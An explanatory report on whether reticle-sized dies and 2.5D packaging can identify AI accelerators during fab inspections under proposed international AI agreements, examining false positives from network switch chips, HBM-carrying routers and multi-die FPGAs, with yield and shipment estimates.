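# Non-AI chips that share reticle-sized dies and 2.5D packaging with AI accelerators

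## Die size and packaging as signs of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built mainly to train or run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The factories that make accelerators also make chips for phones, servers and network equipment, often with the same machines, but most current accelerators differ from most of these chips in two ways. Their main die, the rectangular piece of silicon that carries the circuit, is nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. They also use 2.5D packaging, in which several dies sit side by side in one package and exchange data through small silicon bridges or an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring beneath the dies.

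Other products, including network switch chips, large programmable chips and some server processors, also have reticle-sized dies, 2.5D packaging or both. Counting accelerators by these features would therefore include some chips that are not accelerators. It would also miss accelerators that lack the features.

### Why anyone would count accelerators in a factory

Interest in these signs comes mostly from proposals for international agreements on AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators, so knowing where they are tells a government a good deal about who could train one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect, distributed training could let many small sites work as one, and the chip supply chain is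 narrow enough to monitor. Under this scheme, inspectors must first register each chip somewhere, and the fabrication plant, or fab, is one candidate.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification includes checking that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Counting chips at the factory would help, because inspectors could look for any chip that they registered at the fab but never saw arrive anywhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a stricter use of fab inspections, to check that a plant makes no more than a permitted number of chips, or makes only authorised designs.

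The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. Its Article VI puts AI chips under monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until they reach a declared data centre. A governing council could also cap the number made each year. Other chips get much lighter treatment, and parties could trade them freely among themselves. This scheme depends on sorting chips correctly at the factory. The paper also mentions a fallback, a ban on all new AI chips, which needs the same sorting because inspectors would still have to confirm that the fabs were making only other products.

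In the notes to their draft, Scher and colleagues give conflicting assessments of how easily inspectors could tell AI chips from other chips. They first say that although some of the same processes also make other products, such as smartphone chips, the chips themselves are "easily differentiated". Current AI chips, they write, have a large capacity of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory placed beside the processor) and specialised components for multiplying matrices. But they also say that chip production is harder to monitor than missile production, because a chip's outward characteristics reveal so little about its function. They compare it with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, where size narrowed the search considerably because inspectors at former missile plants could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile.

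Someone with the design files or an opened package can tell an AI accelerator from a phone chip. But that comparison is easy because phone chips are small and usually have no interposer, and an inspector on a factory floor may have neither the files nor an opened package.

### Where the limit of 26 by 33 mm comes from

A fab builds circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across in modern plants. The textbook chapter *Overview of Lithography* describes the basic cycle. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the image of a patterned glass plate (the mask, or reticle) onto it, develops the film, and then etches or treats the places the film no longer covers. It repeats the cycle for each layer of the circuit.

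On leading-edge machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, the optics shrink the mask pattern by a factor of four, so one exposure covers only a small rectangle of the wafer, called the exposure field. Light passes through a narrow slit and scans across the field as the mask and wafer move in step, the mask four times as fast. The machine then moves the wafer and exposes the next field. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives almost 100 exposures per wafer. Only about 60 complete fields of the maximum size fit, so the figure presumably includes partial fields at the wafer's edge, where smaller dies can still be complete.

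The size of the glass mask limits one side of the exposure field. A standard mask is 152 mm (six inches) square. If the machine needs a 10 mm border at each edge to hold it, 132 mm remain for the pattern, which is printed at a quarter of that size, or 33 mm. *EUV High-NA scanner to extend EUV single exposure* (van Schoot, van Setten and colleagues, 2016) shows the other side as 104 mm on the mask and 26 mm on the wafer. That side runs along the slit, and the optics limit it because lenses and mirrors keep an image accurate only over a limited width. The reticle limit is therefore 26 × 33 = 858 mm².

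A lower reduction factor would print a larger field from the same glass mask, but it would also shrink the mask's flaws less. *Factors that determine the optimum reduction factor for wafer steppers* (1999) describes the fourfold reduction as a compromise among lens size, usable mask area, glass size and the number of wafers a machine can process.

### Why designers go near the limit anyway

Large dies are expensive for two reasons, and simple formulas capture both. The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer of diameter d, when each die has area S, is approximately

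N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second, which is subtracted, estimates the dies lost around the rim by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 814 mm², the area of the processor die in Nvidia's H100 accelerator, the first term is 86.8 and the second is 23.4, which leaves about 63 dies. For a 100 mm² die, the terms are 706.9 and 66.6, which leaves about 640. The loss at the rim is more than a quarter of the wafer for the large die and less than a tenth for the small one. The real count also depends on the die's shape. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compares several such formulas with exact counts for dies of different areas and proportions.

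Defects are the other cost. *Integrated Circuit Cost*, a textbook supplement, gives an empirical rule for yield, the share of dies that work:

Yield = 1 / (1 + D × S/2)²

Here D is the number of defects per unit area. At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 91% of the 100 mm² dies and 51% of the 814 mm² dies work. One wafer then gives roughly 580 good small dies or 32 good large ones, so a good large die costs about eighteen times as much as a good small one, for eight times the area.

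Designers accept the yield loss of a large die because data moves faster and with less energy inside a die than between dies. An AI accelerator needs thousands of arithmetic units to share data constantly, so fitting more of them on one die avoids slower transfers between dies. Designers also reduce the yield loss by building the die from many identical blocks and switching off faulty ones. Nellis, in *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools* (Reuters, September 2026), puts the practical limit on die size with current extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines at about 800 mm² and reports that Nvidia, Google and others design up to that limit.

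The maximum die size is smaller on the newest lithography machines. These high-NA (high numerical aperture) machines use optics that take in a wider cone of light and so print finer features, but the wide angles would ruin the image contrast at the mask. Van Schoot and colleagues, engineers at ASML and the optics maker Zeiss, solved this by raising the reduction to eight times along the scan direction and leaving it at four times across. The same mask area then prints a field of 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

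Making a bigger die on such a machine requires stitching two exposures together, which slows production and adds a seam where yield problems often appear, according to TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*. ASML says Intel already prints selected layers of some products this way or with layouts that fit the smaller field. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced accelerators, plans to use the machines in high-volume production from 2030. TSMC (2026) and ASML also aim to have masks of double the width, 12 inches, ready for production by 2033, which would remove the need for stitching. In the years between, some designers may split their accelerators into dies smaller than 429 mm², and a test based on large dies would no longer identify those products.

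### How a 2.5D package goes together

When one die is no longer enough, the designer puts several in a package and tries to make the connections between them as dense as possible. TSMC's main technique is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. In the version with a silicon interposer (CoWoS-S), the work runs as follows:

1. A fab makes the interposers on a wafer of their own. It etches deep holes into the silicon, fills them with copper and builds several layers of fine wiring on top. The interposer carries wiring and needs no transistors for computing, so an older process is good enough.
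2. Machines place tested processor dies and memory stacks face down on the interposer wafer and join them to it through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. A resin fills the gaps under and between the dies and holds them in place.
4. The plant grinds the interposer wafer down from the back until the copper-filled holes come through, then adds larger solder bumps there.
5. A saw cuts the wafer into modules. Each module goes onto a package substrate, a small multi-layer circuit board, and gets a lid or a stiffening ring before the final tests.

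CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with layers of organic material and copper. CoWoS-L also uses an organic interposer, but embeds small pieces of silicon where the wiring has to be densest.

Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) reverses the order. The fab makes only small slivers of silicon with dense wiring, called bridges. The substrate manufacturer sets these into cavities in the package substrate and builds further wiring layers over them. The assembly plant then places the dies side by side, so that the edges of two neighbouring dies lie over the same bridge. Fine bumps at those edges connect to the bridge, and coarser bumps across the rest of the die connect straight to the substrate. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, EMIB does a similar job to CoWoS without a large interposer, which is costly and takes up space.

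HBM is the main reason that accelerators need 2.5D packaging. Each HBM unit is a stack of memory dies with copper connections running vertically through the silicon, and it exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand parallel lines. An ordinary substrate cannot fit so many lines in so little space. Grunewald and Phenicie note that TSMC packages the H100's processor alongside six HBM stacks. In practice, then, HBM beside a processor implies 2.5D packaging. A 2.5D package can also lack HBM, since an interposer or bridge can instead join two processor dies, or connect a processor to its input and output circuits.

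### What an inspector could see at each stage

In the fab, robots move the wafers between machines in closed pods, so an inspector would need the operator to open one. The inspector could then see the grid of dies on a patterned wafer with the naked eye and measure it with a ruler. A wafer of large dies has about 60 rectangles, one per exposure field, while a wafer of 100 mm² dies has about 640, with up to eight per field. The mask also shows whether the dies are large, because it carries one copy of the circuit for a large die and several for a smaller one.

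The circuit's purpose is much harder to see. The matrix-multiply components that Scher and colleagues list lie under many layers of metal, and finding them requires the design files or a laboratory that can strip the die. The HBM is absent when the processor wafer leaves the fab, because memory companies make it in their own plants and it is attached to the processor only during packaging. Die size is therefore visible at that point, but neither of the two features behind the words "easily differentiated" is.

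Testing and cutting come next, usually at another site. An inspector there could count the working dies, which matters for any production limit. Counting wafers gives only a rough estimate, because a wafer with 63 dies might yield 32 good ones at one defect rate and 50 at a lower one. The test programs would also reveal much about a chip's function, though companies guard them closely.

An inspector can see the most on the packaging line, after the dies are placed and before any lid is fitted. On a CoWoS line, the interposer wafer carries repeated clusters, each with a large processor die and memory stacks along its sides. A wafer holds few of these clusters. If each interposer had an area of 2,500 mm², about three exposure fields, the dies-per-wafer formula would give about 15 per wafer. EMIB is harder to recognize because the bridges are already inside the substrate and only the close spacing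 of the dies hints at them, though an x-ray image would show them. Once a lid is on, an inspector without x-ray equipment has only the outer dimensions and the printed part number to go by, and a dishonest manufacturer could falsify the part number.

### Two markers and their errors

At the fab, a simple test called the die-size marker flags every large die (600 mm² or more, about 70% of the reticle limit) as a possible AI accelerator. That threshold is a working choice with no legal standing, though a US export rule already uses a related quantity, transistor count. At the packaging plant, a second simple test, the interposer marker, flags every chip with 2.5D packaging, whether it uses a full interposer or bridges.

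A false positive is a chip that a marker wrongly flags as an AI accelerator, such as a network switch chip with an 800 mm² die. A false negative is an accelerator that a marker misses, such as one assembled from 400 mm² dies. Under a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, a false positive would subject a non-AI chip to registration and tracking, while a false negative would let an accelerator leave the factory unrecorded. Raising the die-size threshold to 800 mm² would flag fewer switch chips but miss more accelerators.

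How often a flag is wrong depends on the marker and also on what the factory makes. Suppose a marker catches every accelerator and wrongly flags one in five other chips. On a line where 90 of every 100 chips are accelerators, it raises 92 flags and 2 of them are wrong. On a line with 10 accelerators in every 100, it raises 28 flags and 18 are wrong. In general, if accelerators make up a share p of production, and the marker flags a share h of accelerators and a share f of everything else, the proportion of wrong flags is

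f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + hp)

An inspector therefore needs to know what share of wafers and packaging capacity each chip type uses, as well as which types have large dies or interposers. A specialised chip that sells in the thousands barely changes the count of AI accelerators even if every unit is mistaken for one, while a mass-market product could add enough false positives to outnumber the real accelerators. The count also depends on whether the inspector is counting dies or finished packages. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators put two dies of nearly the maximum size in one package, so a count of large dies at the fab is twice the number of finished accelerators even when every die is identified correctly.

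## Network switch and router chips

A network switch connects many computers and forwards each message to the right one. The chip at its centre can have a die as large as an AI accelerator's, for reasons that predate the AI boom. Data travels in packets, short blocks that each start with a header giving the destination address. A packet enters the chip through a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), a circuit that turns the fast signal on a cable into slower parallel data. A processing pipeline reads the header, looks up the address in a table and picks an exit port. If that port is busy, the packet waits in buffer memory. A second pipeline then updates the header, and another SerDes sends the packet out.

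Wheeler (2019), in *Tomahawk 4 Switch First to 25.6Tbps*, describes a switch chip from the US company Broadcom. The Tomahawk 4 has 64 port blocks with eight SerDes each, a set of pipelines, and a traffic manager with one buffer that all the ports share. The SerDes sit at the edge of the die, as Chen, Pal and Kumar note for the next chip in the line in *Waferscale Network Switches*, and space there is limited. Doubling the edge length of a square die quadruples its area, so a designer who wants twice the throughput must at some point make each SerDes faster instead of adding more.

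Pipelines, lookup tables and buffers also fill the middle of the die. Broadcom doubled the number of pipelines in the Tomahawk 4 rather than raise their clock speed. Wheeler notes that each extra pipeline usually needs its own copy of the lookup tables, so the tables take up twice the area without holding more addresses. Die area also limits the buffer. The Tomahawk 3 had 64 MB, and he estimated 80 to 100 MB for its successor, well short of double. Newer processes help less than they once did. According to *Chiplets* (2023), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, on-chip memory became no denser between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes.

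Buyers still want the largest chip available, because it replaces six chips of half the capacity. The Next Platform, a trade publication, gives the example of connecting 256 servers at 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each. A single Tomahawk 4 has enough ports for all of them, but the same job takes six 128-port Tomahawk 3 chips. Four of the six each connect 64 servers and use their other 64 ports to link to the remaining two, which join the four together. Peter Del Vecchio, Broadcom's product manager for the line, said the single chip cuts both cost and power by 75%.

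### Broadcom's Tomahawk chips

Broadcom sells three families of these chips. Tomahawk is for the largest data centres, Trident mainly for company networks, and Jericho for telecoms operators and other networks that need deep buffers. The first Tomahawk, in 2014, had 7 billion transistors and a throughput of 3.2 terabits per second (Tb/s). The three latest full-size generations are much larger:

| Chip | Throughput | SerDes lanes | Process | Transistors | Dies | Die area |
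|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 4 (2019) | 25.6 Tb/s | 512 at 50 Gb/s | 7 nm | over 31 billion | one | not public |
| Tomahawk 5 (2022) | 51.2 Tb/s | 512 at 100 Gb/s | 5 nm | not published | one | 800 mm², not a measurement |
| Tomahawk 6 (2025) | 102.4 Tb/s | 512 at 200 Gb/s or 1,024 at 100 Gb/s | 3 nm | not published | core die and input-output dies | not public |

Broadcom does not disclose die areas, and no measured area for any of the three chips appears to be public. The Next Platform suspected that the Tomahawk 4 was pushing against the reticle limit because it has more transistors than the Trident 4, which has 21 billion on the same process and was not at the limit.

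Transistor count is a poor guide to die area. Nvidia's A100 accelerator, also a 7 nm chip, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At that density the Tomahawk 4 would need only about 470 mm², which is not a large die. The real die is probably bigger, because SerDes are partly analogue and have fewer transistors per square millimetre. The Tomahawk 4's transistor count puts it just over the 30-billion-transistor threshold in a US export rule, but the count alone is consistent with any area from about 470 to 858 mm².

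Chen and colleagues give the Tomahawk 5's area as 800 mm² and its power as 500 W, citing Broadcom's product page for both rather than a measurement. In Gazettabyte's *Broadcom samples the first 51.2-terabit switch chip*, Del Vecchio says the chip is "not reticule-limited" and that the move to 5 nm helped. This is consistent with an area of 800 mm², which is 58 mm² below the reticle limit. The die-size marker would flag the chip even if its true area were a quarter smaller. The public summary of TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM78900 StrataXGS Tomahawk 5 Ethernet Switch TSMC N5 HPC FinFET Process* gives no area, but it advertises a detailed analysis of the die, which an inspectorate could buy and which could settle the question.

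Broadcom kept to one die longer than its competitors did, to avoid the extra delay and power of moving data between dies. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* reports that the Tomahawk 5 was the only 51.2 Tb/s switch chip on a single die, and that every rival put its SerDes on separate small dies, or chiplets, around a central one. Marvell (2021), one of those rivals, had already written that wired network products needed more silicon than fits in a reticle.

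Broadcom also split the Tomahawk 6 into several dies. The core die handles packet processing and traffic management, and in the 200 Gb/s version it is surrounded by four chiplets with 128 SerDes each. Broadcom confirmed to The Next Platform that all the parts are 3 nm. Del Vecchio told the trade site Gazettabyte that both versions use the same core die and differ only in their chiplets. An inspector would therefore see only one core product at the fab but two products at the packaging plant. *The Massive Size of Broadcom Tomahawk 6 102.4T Switch Chips*, from the server hardware review site ServeTheHome, shows both packages with their chiplets visible, and the 1,024-lane version is much larger.

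It is not known whether the Tomahawk 6 core die is large. Moving the SerDes off it freed a good deal of area, but Broadcom then had to double the packet processing, and Del Vecchio says some traffic-management structures became four times as complex. Nvidia's switch of the same throughput, the closest comparison, has a reticle-sized central die, so the Tomahawk 6 core is probably large too. The chiplets are probably far below 600 mm², so a count of large dies at the fab would flag only one die per package.

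### Nvidia's Quantum and Spectrum chips

Nvidia makes switch chips for two network standards, Quantum for InfiniBand and Spectrum for Ethernet. Its latest models use co-packaged optics, in which small optical engines beside the switch die convert electrical signals to light. This saves power compared with an ordinary switch, where the signals travel 15 to 30 cm from the chip to plug-in modules on the front panel before being converted.

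*Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes how Nvidia's Quantum-X and Spectrum-X Photonics switches reach similar throughput in different ways. The Quantum-X box holds four separate packages. Each has 18 optical engines around a single die, which includes the SerDes and handles 28.8 Tb/s, for a total of 115.2 Tb/s per box. Spectrum-X Photonics puts 102.4 Tb/s into one package. A reticle-sized die in the centre processes the packets, and eight input-output chiplets, two on each side, carry 64 SerDes lanes each. Four of the package's 36 optical engines are spares, because Nvidia solders the engines to the substrate and a broken one is hard to replace. A larger Spectrum box contains four of these packages.

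TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Commercializes Silicon Photonics with InfiniBand and Ethernet Switches* (2025) gives the same arrangement of dies. Both chips have now gone from plans to products. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing hardware, records that the cloud company Lambda put Quantum-X Photonics switches into production use in June 2026. NVIDIA has since announced that Spectrum-6, the Ethernet chip, has arrived in AI data centres.

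Nvidia publishes transistor counts for several of its switch chips but not their areas, so density is again the only guide:

- The Quantum-2, an earlier InfiniBand chip, has 57 billion transistors on a 7 nm process, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch*. At the A100's density that would take about 870 mm², slightly more than one exposure field. If the chip is a single die, it must be packed a little more tightly than the A100 and is very likely close to the limit.
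- The Spectrum-4 has 100 billion transistors, made on the same TSMC process as the H100, as Wheeler, in *Nvidia Reveals 51Tbps Ethernet Switch*, reports. The H100 fits 80 billion on 814 mm². At that density the Spectrum-4 would need about 1,020 mm², which fits with a report by The Next Platform that the chip is a collection of chiplets. The size of the largest one is not public.
- The NVLink Switch chip connects graphics processors within a rack. Converge Digest, a networking news site, gives 50 billion transistors on a closely related process. That implies about 510 mm², below the 600 mm² threshold, but a layout only 15% less dense would reach it.

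This last chip matters more than its size suggests, because Nvidia uses so many of them.

### Multi-die packages with and without an interposer

A multi-chip module can hold several dies without 2.5D packaging, by placing them directly on an ordinary organic substrate and connecting them through the substrate's coarser wiring. APNIC's example is AMD's first Epyc server processor, from 2017, which joins four dies of about 200 mm² this way. The two designs differ in the spacing of their solder bumps, which is 25 to 40 micrometres between a die and a silicon interposer and 100 to 200 micrometres between an interposer and the substrate. An inspector with a microscope could see this difference in a module before the dies are attached.

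Public evidence does not establish which kind of package Broadcom uses for the Tomahawk 6. Gazettabyte's coverage of the Tomahawk 5 launch listed the cost of an interposer among the reasons against splitting a switch chip, which suggests that the Tomahawk 6, which is split, has one. But AMD's processors show that a split chip does not need an interposer. Del Vecchio later described fast, low-power links between the Tomahawk 6's dies and a long effort to stop the huge package from warping, but mentioned neither an interposer nor a bridge. Using an interposer as the marker might therefore include the Tomahawk 6 or miss it.

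The evidence leans towards Nvidia's photonic switches using an ordinary substrate rather than a silicon interposer. Patel and colleagues call the Spectrum package a multi-chip module and describe optical engines soldered to the substrate. The Quantum-X package has only one switch die, so it needs no interposer to join switch dies. But Sun, an engineer writing on a personal page, puts Quantum-X's optical assemblies on "the switch package's interposer", and *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, a set of slides by an Nvidia executive (Shainer, 2025), labels one of the optical parts an interposer. Engineers also use that word for simple carrier boards and for the contact layers under removable parts. The Quantum-X assemblies are detachable, so the label may well refer to a part like these, and it is weak evidence of a silicon interposer under the switch die.

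Some large packages are certainly ordinary. Broadcom's Ramon 3 forwards traffic between Jericho chips and handles 51.2 Tb/s. TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM88920 StrataDNX™ Ramon3 51.2Tb/s Fabric Element BGA Exploratory Packaging Report* describes a die mounted on an organic substrate with more than 9,000 connections, and the die is very small relative to the package. The package is large to fit all those connections, so its size doesn't indicate the size of the die.

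Co-packaged optics could move more switches onto interposers. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) explains that an interposer lets the optical engines sit closer to the switch die and makes the package smaller. The interposer also adds cost, makes cooling harder, and limits how many engines fit around the die. TSMC still plans to use this approach, and Signal Integrity Journal reports that it aims to integrate its optical engines fully into CoWoS packages in 2026. These switches would trigger the interposer marker even without HBM, and would use some CoWoS capacity.

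### Router chips that carry HBM

Routers, which join separate networks, often send data over long distances, so they need much larger buffers than a switch inside one building. When a distant link becomes congested, the sender keeps transmitting until feedback reaches it, and the router has to store the data that arrives during this delay.

Broadcom (2026) intends its newest router chip, the 51.2 Tb/s Jericho 4, for links between data centres 1 to 100 km apart. Light takes about half a millisecond to cross 100 km of fibre, so a congestion warning to the sender takes about a millisecond to have an effect at the router. In that time, the chip can receive 6.4 gigabytes at its full rate, which would fill a 100 MB on-chip buffer in about 16 microseconds. A single stack of HBM3, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, holds up to 24 gigabytes, according to APNIC.

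Network companies wanted memory inside the package even before HBM existed. Cisco built its own memory dies because it could not buy suitable ones, according to a summary by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, of a talk on Cisco's ten years of work with chiplets. HBM replaced external memory in network chips from 2018. Broadcom announced the Jericho 2 with HBM in March of that year, and its successors also use HBM. According to The Next Platform's *Arista Modular Switches Aim At Scale Across Networks, Hit Scale Out, Too*, every chip of the Jericho 3 class, made on a 5 nm process, has a small buffer on the die and a deep one in HBM on the package. Packets go to the HBM only when the small buffer overflows. Brendan Gibbs of the switch maker Arista compares the deep buffer to an insurance policy, and some customers tune their networks so that they never use it.

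To an inspector at a packaging plant, a Jericho would look much like an accelerator, with a processor die and memory stacks side by side on dense wiring. The interposer marker would flag it, and so would a check for HBM, one of the two features that Scher and colleagues rely on to tell AI chips from others. But they specify a large capacity of HBM, and a router that has to hold several gigabytes of overflow needs far less memory than an accelerator. Even the H100, now several years old, has 80 GB. A test that counted the stacks or added up their capacity could exclude most routers, at least until router buffers grow or someone builds an accelerator with little HBM. The die-size marker might also flag a Jericho at the fab, but its die area is not public either.

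A data centre can contain many of these chips. The Next Platform describes a three-tier network for 27,648 graphics processors with 1,728 switches in the tier nearest the processors. If each of these switches contains one Jericho 3-AI, the version Arista uses in its switches for such networks, the cluster has one HBM-carrying network chip for every 16 accelerators.

### How many large switch chips ship each year

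AI clusters now drive sales of the largest switch chips, although the chips don't run AI models. Del Vecchio told Gazettabyte that Broadcom designed the Tomahawk 5 mainly for general data centres, and that demand shifted to AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Broadcom designed the Tomahawk 6 for AI clusters from the start. *Cisco's Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026) reports that Cisco also presented its competing 102.4 Tb/s chip, the G300, as designed for AI clusters. A switch chip is still a false positive under the definition used here, but the wafer estimate requires a decision on whether a chip sold only for AI clusters should count as non-AI.

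The link to AI also makes it possible to estimate the number of switch chips from the number of accelerators. In a network that can carry every accelerator's full traffic at once, each tier of switches carries that traffic twice, once on the links below it and once on those above. The top tier has no links above it and carries it once. For N accelerators with bandwidth b each, L tiers, and chips of capacity C, the number of switch chips is

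N × b × (2L − 1) / C

Broadcom's example network connects 131,072 accelerators at 200 Gb/s each. It would need 768 Tomahawk 6 chips in two tiers, or 2,560 chips of 51.2 Tb/s in three tiers. That is 3.3 times as many chips, the same ratio The Next Platform reports.

The main network of a current Nvidia cluster provides 800 Gb/s per graphics processor, according to Patel and colleagues. At that bandwidth, a million accelerators need about 78,000 chips of the 51.2 Tb/s generation in three tiers, or 23,000 of the 102.4 Tb/s generation in two. The Arista network above uses somewhat more, with 2,538 switches in all, or about 92,000 per million accelerators. If data centres installed a hypothetical 10 million accelerators in a year, they would need between 230,000 and 780,000 large switch chips. Operators who accept some congestion need fewer, and traffic outside AI clusters adds to the total.

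Revenue gives a rough check on the number of chips sold. Lightwave's *AI demands drive 51.2 Tbps chips forecast to surpass $2B* reports a forecast by the research firm LightCounting that sales of 51.2 Tb/s chips would grow past $2 billion. The forecast was made before the 102.4 Tb/s chips reached the market. Broadcom does not publish its prices, but at an assumed $5,000 to $10,000 per chip, $2 billion in sales would be 200,000 to 400,000 chips.

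A reasonable working estimate is half a million switch chips a year, with a plausible range of 200,000 to 800,000. The total depends heavily on the mix of generations, because the newer chip cuts the number needed by more than two-thirds. Broadcom (2026) announced in March that the Tomahawk 6 was shipping in production volume. DRI reported that switches with 800 Gb/s ports still made up the vast majority of Ethernet shipments for AI clusters in the second quarter, but both generations can supply such ports, so the figure does not show how far the newer chip has replaced the older one. Photonic switches are a small part of the total so far. Patel and colleagues expected 10,000 to 15,000 of them in 2026, or at most 60,000 switch dies at four packages per switch.

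The estimate leaves out the switches inside each rack, which carry far more traffic than the main network. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 graphics processors, each with 7.2 Tb/s of bandwidth, through a single tier of NVLink Switch chips that handle 28.8 Tb/s each. The formula gives 18 switch chips per rack, or 250,000 per million processors, at least three times the number in the main network. Each chip has an estimated area of 510 mm², so none counts as a large die. If the true area is above 600 mm², switch chips would produce several times as many false positives.

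Ethernet is also moving into the rack. The research firm Crehan expects the Ethernet bandwidth used there to grow 200-fold in five years (Carroll, 2026). Broadcom offers the Tomahawk 6 for use both inside racks and in the main network. At 7.2 Tb/s per accelerator, a million accelerators would need about 70,000 Tomahawk 6 chips inside their racks, three times as many as the two-tier network between racks would need.

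## Large FPGAs built from several dies

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner can configure its circuit after manufacture. Most of its area is a grid of small logic blocks connected by wires and switches. The main part of a block is a look-up table, a tiny memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. A table with six inputs has 64 entries, which can be set to produce any logic function of those inputs. Other memory cells set the switches that connect the blocks. The owner changes the circuit by loading a new file. *Reverse-engineering the first FPGA chip, the XC2064* (2020) credits the invention to Ross Freeman, a co-founder of the US company Xilinx, whose first FPGA had 64 logic blocks. The largest FPGAs today have millions of them.

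An FPGA's switches and memory cells take up space, so it needs far more silicon than a fixed chip with the same function. AMD (2023), which bought Xilinx in 2022, calls this a "programmability tax". As a result, customers with big circuits always want a bigger FPGA. Xilinx (2010) announced that it would meet this demand by putting several dies in one package. It named the technique stacked silicon interconnect, although the dies lie side by side. Semiconductor Digest's *Xilinx FPGA boasts 6.8B transistors* (2011) dates the first shipments to October 2011. Nvidia's first data-centre processor on an interposer, the P100, came out in 2016.

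### Why FPGAs came before accelerators

Customers could already split a circuit too large for one FPGA across several on a board, but the chips had too few pins to exchange all the signals. *Xilinx SSI Technology Concept to Silicon Development Overview* (Lakka, 2012) reports that the largest Xilinx FPGA had 364 input-output connections per thousand logic cells (a standard unit of FPGA capacity) in 1995, but only two in 2008. Many signals can take turns on one pin, but this adds delay and uses more power, according to Electronic Design's *Virtex-7 uses 2.5-D technology to deliver 6.8 billion transistors*.

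An FPGA is unusually easy to divide into several dies. Madden (2013), in *Heterogeneous 3-D stacking, can we have the best of both (technology) worlds*, lists the reasons that the first logic product of this kind was an FPGA. Long wires already ran across the grid, which gave a natural place to divide it. Xilinx designed all the dies itself, so it did not have to wait for another company's part, whereas an accelerator with HBM depends on a memory maker. Xilinx's customers were also willing to pay for large FPGAs.

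### The Virtex-7 2000T

The 2000T, the first of these products, has four identical 28 nm dies, which Xilinx calls slices. They sit on an older-generation 65 nm silicon interposer with four layers of wiring. Madden gives the interposer's area as about 775 mm², so each slice can be at most about 194 mm². The interposer marker would flag the finished chip, although the slices are too small for the die-size marker to flag. Together the slices have 6.8 billion transistors and almost two million logic cells, about twice as many cells as the largest FPGA on a single 28 nm die.

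In *Multiple Dice Working as One* (2016), Nasiri, Shaikh and colleagues used Xilinx's design software to count 13,440 wires at each boundary between slices, about 23% of the number that cross a similar line inside a slice. A signal takes about a nanosecond to cross the interposer, compared with an eighth to a quarter of a nanosecond along an ordinary wire on the die.

To measure the effect of limited wiring and added delay between dies, the researchers modified a standard research program for FPGA design to lay out test circuits on hypothetical multi-die chips. When the interposer supplied 20% of the normal wiring, the circuits were only a little harder to connect. At 10%, the channels between logic blocks had to be 70% wider. The extra nanosecond of delay slowed circuits on a two-die chip by 11% on average. Xilinx's 23% is therefore enough, provided the software keeps blocks that exchange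 many signals on the same die.

Unlike a multi-die switch chip, an FPGA cut into slices like these almost has to use 2.5D packaging, because an ordinary package could not provide even that many connections. On the 2000T the solder bumps are 45 micrometres apart, and the bumps for one boundary take up 27 mm² of a slice. *3D-IC Technologies and 3D FPGA* (Wu, 2015) gives 100 micrometres as the closest spacing on an ordinary substrate. At that spacing the same bumps would need 134 mm². The two middle slices, which have a neighbour on each side, would need 269 mm² each, more than their whole area.

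### Four medium dies or one huge one

Smaller dies also waste less silicon. In the simplest defect model, the Poisson model, defects fall on the wafer at random and independently of one another. If there are D of them per unit area, a die of area A has none with probability

Yield = e^(−DA)

Nasiri and colleagues apply this to an FPGA of 600 mm², made either as one die or as four slices of 150 mm². They compare a new process with one defect per square centimetre and a mature process with a tenth as many:

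| Process | Yield of the 600 mm² die | Yield of a 150 mm² slice | Working FPGAs per wafer, one die each | Working FPGAs per wafer, four slices each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.25% | 22% | 0.3 | 27 |
| Mature | 55% | 86% | 67 | 105 |

Cutting a die into n slices multiplies the output by e^(DA(1 − 1/n)), which is about 90 for the new process and 1.6 for the mature one. The gain depends entirely on testing the slices before assembly and discarding the bad ones. If the plant assembled four untested slices, all four would work with probability (e^(−DA/4))⁴ = e^(−DA), the same as the yield of the single die.

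The factor of 90 is probably too high. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies free of defects than the Poisson model predicts. For the new process, the empirical yield rule used earlier for the H100 gives yields of 6% for the large die and 33% for a slice, an advantage of about five times. For the mature process, the advantage is 1.5 times, close to the Poisson result. Nasiri and colleagues add that interposer and assembly costs may cancel most of such a small gain. Yield is therefore a strong reason to split an FPGA when a process is new, but becomes a weak one as the process matures.

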